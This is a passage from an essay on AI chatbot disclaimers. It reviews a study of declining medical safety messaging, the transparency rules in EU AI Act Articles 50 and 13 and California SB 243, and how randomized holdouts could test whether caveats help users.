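Researchers outside an AI company can't see what users do with its products, but they can count caveats in the model's output. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* did this with 500 medical questions based on common internet searches. The researchers asked each model every question three times and searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

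| Models released in | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (the only one tested) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, six others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

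The decline was less smooth than the averages suggest. If the 2024 average weights nine models equally, the eight other than Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged only about 1.3%, so most models had almost stopped giving disclaimers by then.

The paper also reports that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. An equally weighted average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

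The averages also don't show how much disclaimer rates varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The woman with the bad back would hardly ever have seen one, even in 2022.

These figures measure only whether an answer contained a disclaimer, and they leave out some warnings. The researchers collected the answers through the developer interface, so they didn't count banners in a company's own app. They also didn't count advice to consult a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's limitations. That definition is reasonable, but "check this dose with your pharmacist" may be more useful to a reader than "I am an AI".

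Users could notice more disclaimers when fewer answers carry one. Suppose one model puts a disclaimer on 90% of its answers and users notice 5% of those disclaimers, while another puts one on 10% of its answers and users notice 60% of them. Users then notice a disclaimer on 4.5% of the first model's answers and 6% of the second's.

It is also unclear how often models should include disclaimers. For medical images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The researchers consider this dangerous, since even an accurate model can't replace a doctor, and they recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it would matter a great deal, because Vance and colleagues' results suggest that users would soon ignore a disclaimer that is always worded the same way.

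### What the law asks for

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this information must be "clear and distinguishable" and given no later than the first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

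A notice can meet this requirement without mentioning that the AI makes mistakes. The Commission nevertheless hopes the rules will help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", according to its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The evidence for that is weak. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on trust or any other outcome measured.

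Article 13 requires more, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. The supplier must provide clear, comprehensible instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. These instructions are for the organizations that use the system, not for the applicants or patients it affects. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

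California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot isn't human. The company must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

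| | What the company must display | Must it be clear? | Must the company show that people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50, on chatbots | That the system is AI | Yes | No |
| Article 13 | Accuracy and known risks | Yes | No |
| SB 243 | That the chatbot isn't human | Yes | No |

A regulator could check the display by looking at the screen, but would have to judge how clear it is. None of these provisions sets a target comprehension rate like the FDA's for medicine labels. Article 13 comes closest by requiring "comprehensible" instructions, and a supplier could support its claim to meet that standard by testing the instructions on the people who will use them.

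### Tests of the model and tests of its readers

AI developers publish a good deal of evidence about honesty and uncertainty, much of it in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. System cards mainly cover the model's behaviour, such as how often it makes false statements or admits that it doesn't know something, rather than whether people understand its caveats.

Suppose a system card reports that a new model says "I don't know" to 70% of the questions it can't answer, up from 40% for the old one. Users will see fewer confident falsehoods, which is an improvement. But the figure doesn't show how users treat the model's answers to the remaining 30%. Users who have learned that the new model often says "I don't know" may trust its wrong answers more than they trusted the old model's.

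A developer would need to question people to find out whether they understand a system's stated limitations and uncertainty. A useful report would include how many people took part, how the developer recruited them, what they saw and how many understood it. A help page that lists the model's weaknesses shows only that the information is available.

### Running a holdout

A company could learn much more from a randomized holdout, in which a random group of users keeps the old version of a product while everyone else gets the new one. For example, a chatbot company replacing its general banner with hedges on doubtful answers could keep 5% of users on the banner for three months and compare the two groups each week. The weekly comparisons would also show whether users respond less to the hedges as they get used to them.

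The company should assign each account to one version instead of choosing a version for each answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw hedges on some answers seemed to become warier of answers without them, so showing a user both versions would make the versions harder to compare.

The log could record whether users open a cited source, ask "are you sure?", copy the answer or visit the help page. These records would serve the same purpose as the tablet counts in the Opill study. The company could also ask a random sample of users one comprehension question after a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of users who open a source, the company would need about 15,000 users per group. Most laboratories could not recruit nearly that many people, but a popular chatbot easily has enough users.

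The biggest limitation is that the company usually doesn't know which answers were right. Felt and colleagues similarly couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms. They could assume that turning back was the safe choice, but no single user response is right for every chatbot answer.

One solution is to have experts mark a sample of answers. Suppose they mark 1,000 from each group, 900 right and 100 wrong, and users with the old banner open a source for 10% of both. With the new hedges, the overall rate rises to 15%. That could happen in two very different ways:

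| Answers for which users opened a source | Right (900) | Wrong (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old banner | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| New hedges, users warier of everything | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| New hedges, users warier of wrong answers | 110 | 40 | 150 |

Without the experts' marks, the company would see only the last column and couldn't tell a modest gain from a large one. Even with the marks, it would miss anything that happens away from the screen. For example, if the woman with the bad back reads the leaflet in the packet, the log will record her as having done nothing.

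Marking answers also creates a privacy problem, because someone has to read people's medical questions. Akhawe and Felt avoided this in their browser study by not recording which websites had triggered the SSL warnings. A chatbot company could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Only about 1% of Firefox users had opted in to sharing the data that Akhawe and Felt used.

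Withholding a warning from users to measure its effect raises an ethical question. Felt and colleagues tested only versions that they expected to improve on the existing warning, watched the results closely and were ready to stop if any version made users less safe. A chatbot company could follow the same rules, with extra care over subjects such as medicine. Withholding a new caveat isn't always riskier than showing it, since a badly placed caveat can put people off a correct answer.

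Keeping the old banner as the comparison protects users, but the company cannot learn whether that banner helps unless some users see no banner. It could start by removing the banner only for questions where a mistake would do little harm, such as those about film release dates.
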